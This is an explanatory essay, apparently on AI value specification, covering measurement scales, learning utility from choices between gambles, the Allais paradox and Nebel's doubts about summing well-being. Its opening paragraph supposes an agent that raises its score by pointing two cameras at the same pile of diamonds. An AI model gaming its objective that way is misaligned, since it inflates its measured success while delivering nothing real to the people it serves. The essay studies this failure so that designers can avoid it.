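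The agent must also avoid counting the same thing twice. Suppose one camera shows 700 stones and another shows 500, but 200 stones appear in both views. There are 1,000 stones, but an agent that adds the counts gets 1,200. It could then raise its score by pointing both cameras at the same pile. To prevent this, the model has to recognise when two observations are of the same object.

Arbital suggests that a realistic agent would think about an aeroplane's wings when doing aerodynamics and about atoms only when doing chemistry. Such an agent would have to estimate the number of atoms in a large amount of material from a coarser variable, such as mass. IUPAC's *mole* defines a mole as exactly 6.02214076 × 10²³ entities, and a mole of carbon has a mass of about 12 grams, so a kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Because this conversion only multiplies mass by a constant, an agent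 that applied it to m² would get a "number of atoms" as distorted as its mass variable.

### Learning the distortion from choices

One objection is that the agent may not need an additive scale. A person's utility need not be proportional to the amount of diamond. She might prefer 5 kg for certain to a 50% chance of 12 kg, because the first few kilograms matter most to her. The agent will have to learn a utility curve from her choices anyway, so it could learn one that also corrects the distortion in its code.

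Choices between gambles can provide such a curve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a method that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944. The method sets the utility of having no diamond at 0 and of having 10 kg at 1. The utility of any amount in between is the chance of winning 10 kg, with nothing otherwise, that the person considers as good as having that amount for certain.

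Suppose she considers 1 kg as good as a 10% chance of 10 kg, 5 kg as good as a 50% chance, and 8 kg as good as an 80% chance. An agent that stores m² records utilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 for the codes 1, 25 and 64. It can evaluate an even gamble between 1 and 8 kg by replacing each prize with the equally good chance of 10 kg. Half of 10% plus half of 80% is a 45% chance, which is worse than the 50% chance that matches a certain 5 kg. The agent can therefore correctly choose the certain 5 kg without information that its code is the square of mass.

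Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states when this works. Her preferences must form a weak order, as results on a pan balance do, and meet two further conditions:

- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when each is a prize in a gamble with the same chances and the same alternative prize.

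Her preferences meet all these requirements exactly when some utility function ranks every gamble by its average utility. That function is unique except for the choice of unit and zero, so utility is on an interval scale. The objection is therefore right about gambles on the amount at one site, and the first reversal disappears.

### What the choices have to cover

The method only works for amounts that appear in the choices. A person's choices between gambles on amounts up to 10 kg determine utilities for codes from 0 to 100. If the agent later has a chance to make 100 kg, which has the code 10,000, those choices don't determine its utility. With an additive scale, the designer could at least state a rule for larger amounts, for example that every extra kilogram is worth the same.

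Adding the utilities of parts causes a more serious problem. Suppose the person cares only about total mass, and her utility is its square root. A site with 9 kg has a utility of 3, and a site with 4 kg has a utility of 2. If the agent adds the utilities of separate sites, two 4 kg sites score 4 and beat one 9 kg site. But she prefers 9 kg to 8 kg, so this is the second kind of reversal again, even though the agent has learned her utility for a single site perfectly.

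The third kind can also return, because choices between gambles don't determine where zero utility is. Adding 3 to the utility of every amount at a site would not change any choice between gambles on that site, but it would favour having more sites.

Researchers have also long disputed whether utilities from gambles apply to choices without risk, such as this choice between sites. *Expected utility* (2002) describes Leonard Savage's 1954 warning against confusing these utilities with the older notion of utility in riskless situations. Peter Wakker later called the use of utilities from gambles in decisions under certainty disputable.

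The agent could instead learn from choices between whole arrangements of sites, but it would need many more choices. If each site can hold one of ten amounts, there are 10 possible outcomes for one site, 55 for two sites and 92,378 for ten sites, ignoring which site holds which amount. An agent that could add the masses would need to learn only one curve, giving utility as a function of total mass.

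The agent could also learn the additive scale from her choices. If she considers 7 kg at one site exactly as good as 3 kg at one site and 4 kg at another, she is comparing a whole with its parts, as a balance does. With enough of these comparisons, the agent could relabel its codes so that they add, as in the composition test with hidden loads. So learning from her choices can replace direct tests of the model, but only if those choices include arrangements with different numbers of parts.

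Human choices are also imperfect evidence of what people value. *The Pointers Problem* notes that behaviour depends on a person's estimates, so it cannot reveal how those estimates differ from the truth. If she underestimates how much diamond a large crate holds, the agent may conclude that she cares less about large amounts. Her choices may also give no evidence about things she cares about but can't influence. An AI therefore has to predict the rest of our values from a limited sample, which de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

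Many people also violate independence. In a version of Maurice Allais's paradox that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, one ticket is drawn from 100 to decide the prize. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. They also prefer a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets to one that pays $2,400 on 34. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function fits both preferences, so the curve that the agent learns may depend on which gambles it sees.

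### Values with no obvious way of combining

We know how to combine two amounts of diamond. It is harder to say what combining amounts of well-being (how good things are for a person) would mean. Many philosophers add one person's well-being to another's, and *The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel, 2023) asks whether doing so makes sense.

A scale that gives only order doesn't let us add amounts. On the Mohs scale, diamond's number equals the sum of the numbers for topaz and gypsum, but diamond's hardness is not the sum of their hardnesses. An interval scale that is comparable between people would let us add gains and losses, and so compare outcomes that contain the same people. To say whether an extra person raises the total, we also need a non-arbitrary zero. An agent with the code m + 3 has the same difficulty with extra sites. Nebel adds that we can't solve this by declaring some level to be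 zero, as the Celsius scale does with the freezing point of water.

Choices between gambles do not provide the missing scale either, because they do not give different people's utilities a common unit or zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people could make identical choices even if one finds some outcomes wonderful and others torture, while the second finds them all merely bad.

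Extensive measurement would provide both, if we could find an operation on lives that meets its axioms, and Nebel considers several candidates. His version of the axioms does not require positivity, since some lives may be bad. The zero is then the level of anything that makes no difference when combined with something else.

The first joins stretches of life end to end. Independence, which here corresponds to monotonicity, then implies that only the quality of each stretch matters. A life that gets steadily better would be no better than one with equally good stretches in reverse order. The Archimedean condition implies that enough barely worthwhile moments would be better than any wonderful life, however long.

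Another option is to place whole lives side by side in a population. We then have to say what increases when we combine populations. If we say the population's goodness increases, the axioms imply that the better population is always the one with the greater sum of well-being. Egalitarians reject this, because adding the same third group to two populations can create inequality in one of them and reverse their ranking. If we say the amount of well-being in the population increases, we have assumed the sum we were trying to define.

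We could also imagine one person living all the lives in turn. This depends on a controversial view of personal identity, and it implies that repeating a good life is better no matter how many times the person has already lived it.

Nebel's last proposal combines the basic facts that make a life good or bad, such as someone being happy now. When two facts interact, he replaces them with equally good facts that do not. This avoids the earlier problems, but it assumes that for any set of such facts about many people, a single person could have an equally good set of facts that don't interact. Nebel finds this assumption questionable and concludes that he does not know whether the sum of well-being exists.

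A designer who tells an agent to maximise the sum of a latent variable for well-being therefore takes a position on these questions, perhaps without noticing. Relabelling the variable cannot help until someone chooses an operation, and each candidate operation depends on a disputed view about what makes lives good or who lives them.

Giving up the sum also has a drawback. Suppose well-being has only an interval scale, comparable between people, and the ranking of outcomes must not depend on the scale's arbitrary unit and zero. Nebel reports that, with some modest further assumptions, adding a person then improves the outcome exactly when her well-being is above the average. So if everyone's life were horrible, adding people whose lives were only slightly less horrible would be good. He finds this unacceptable, so he thinks we must either construct a ratio scale for well-being or let the ranking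 depend on more than an interval scale can represent.
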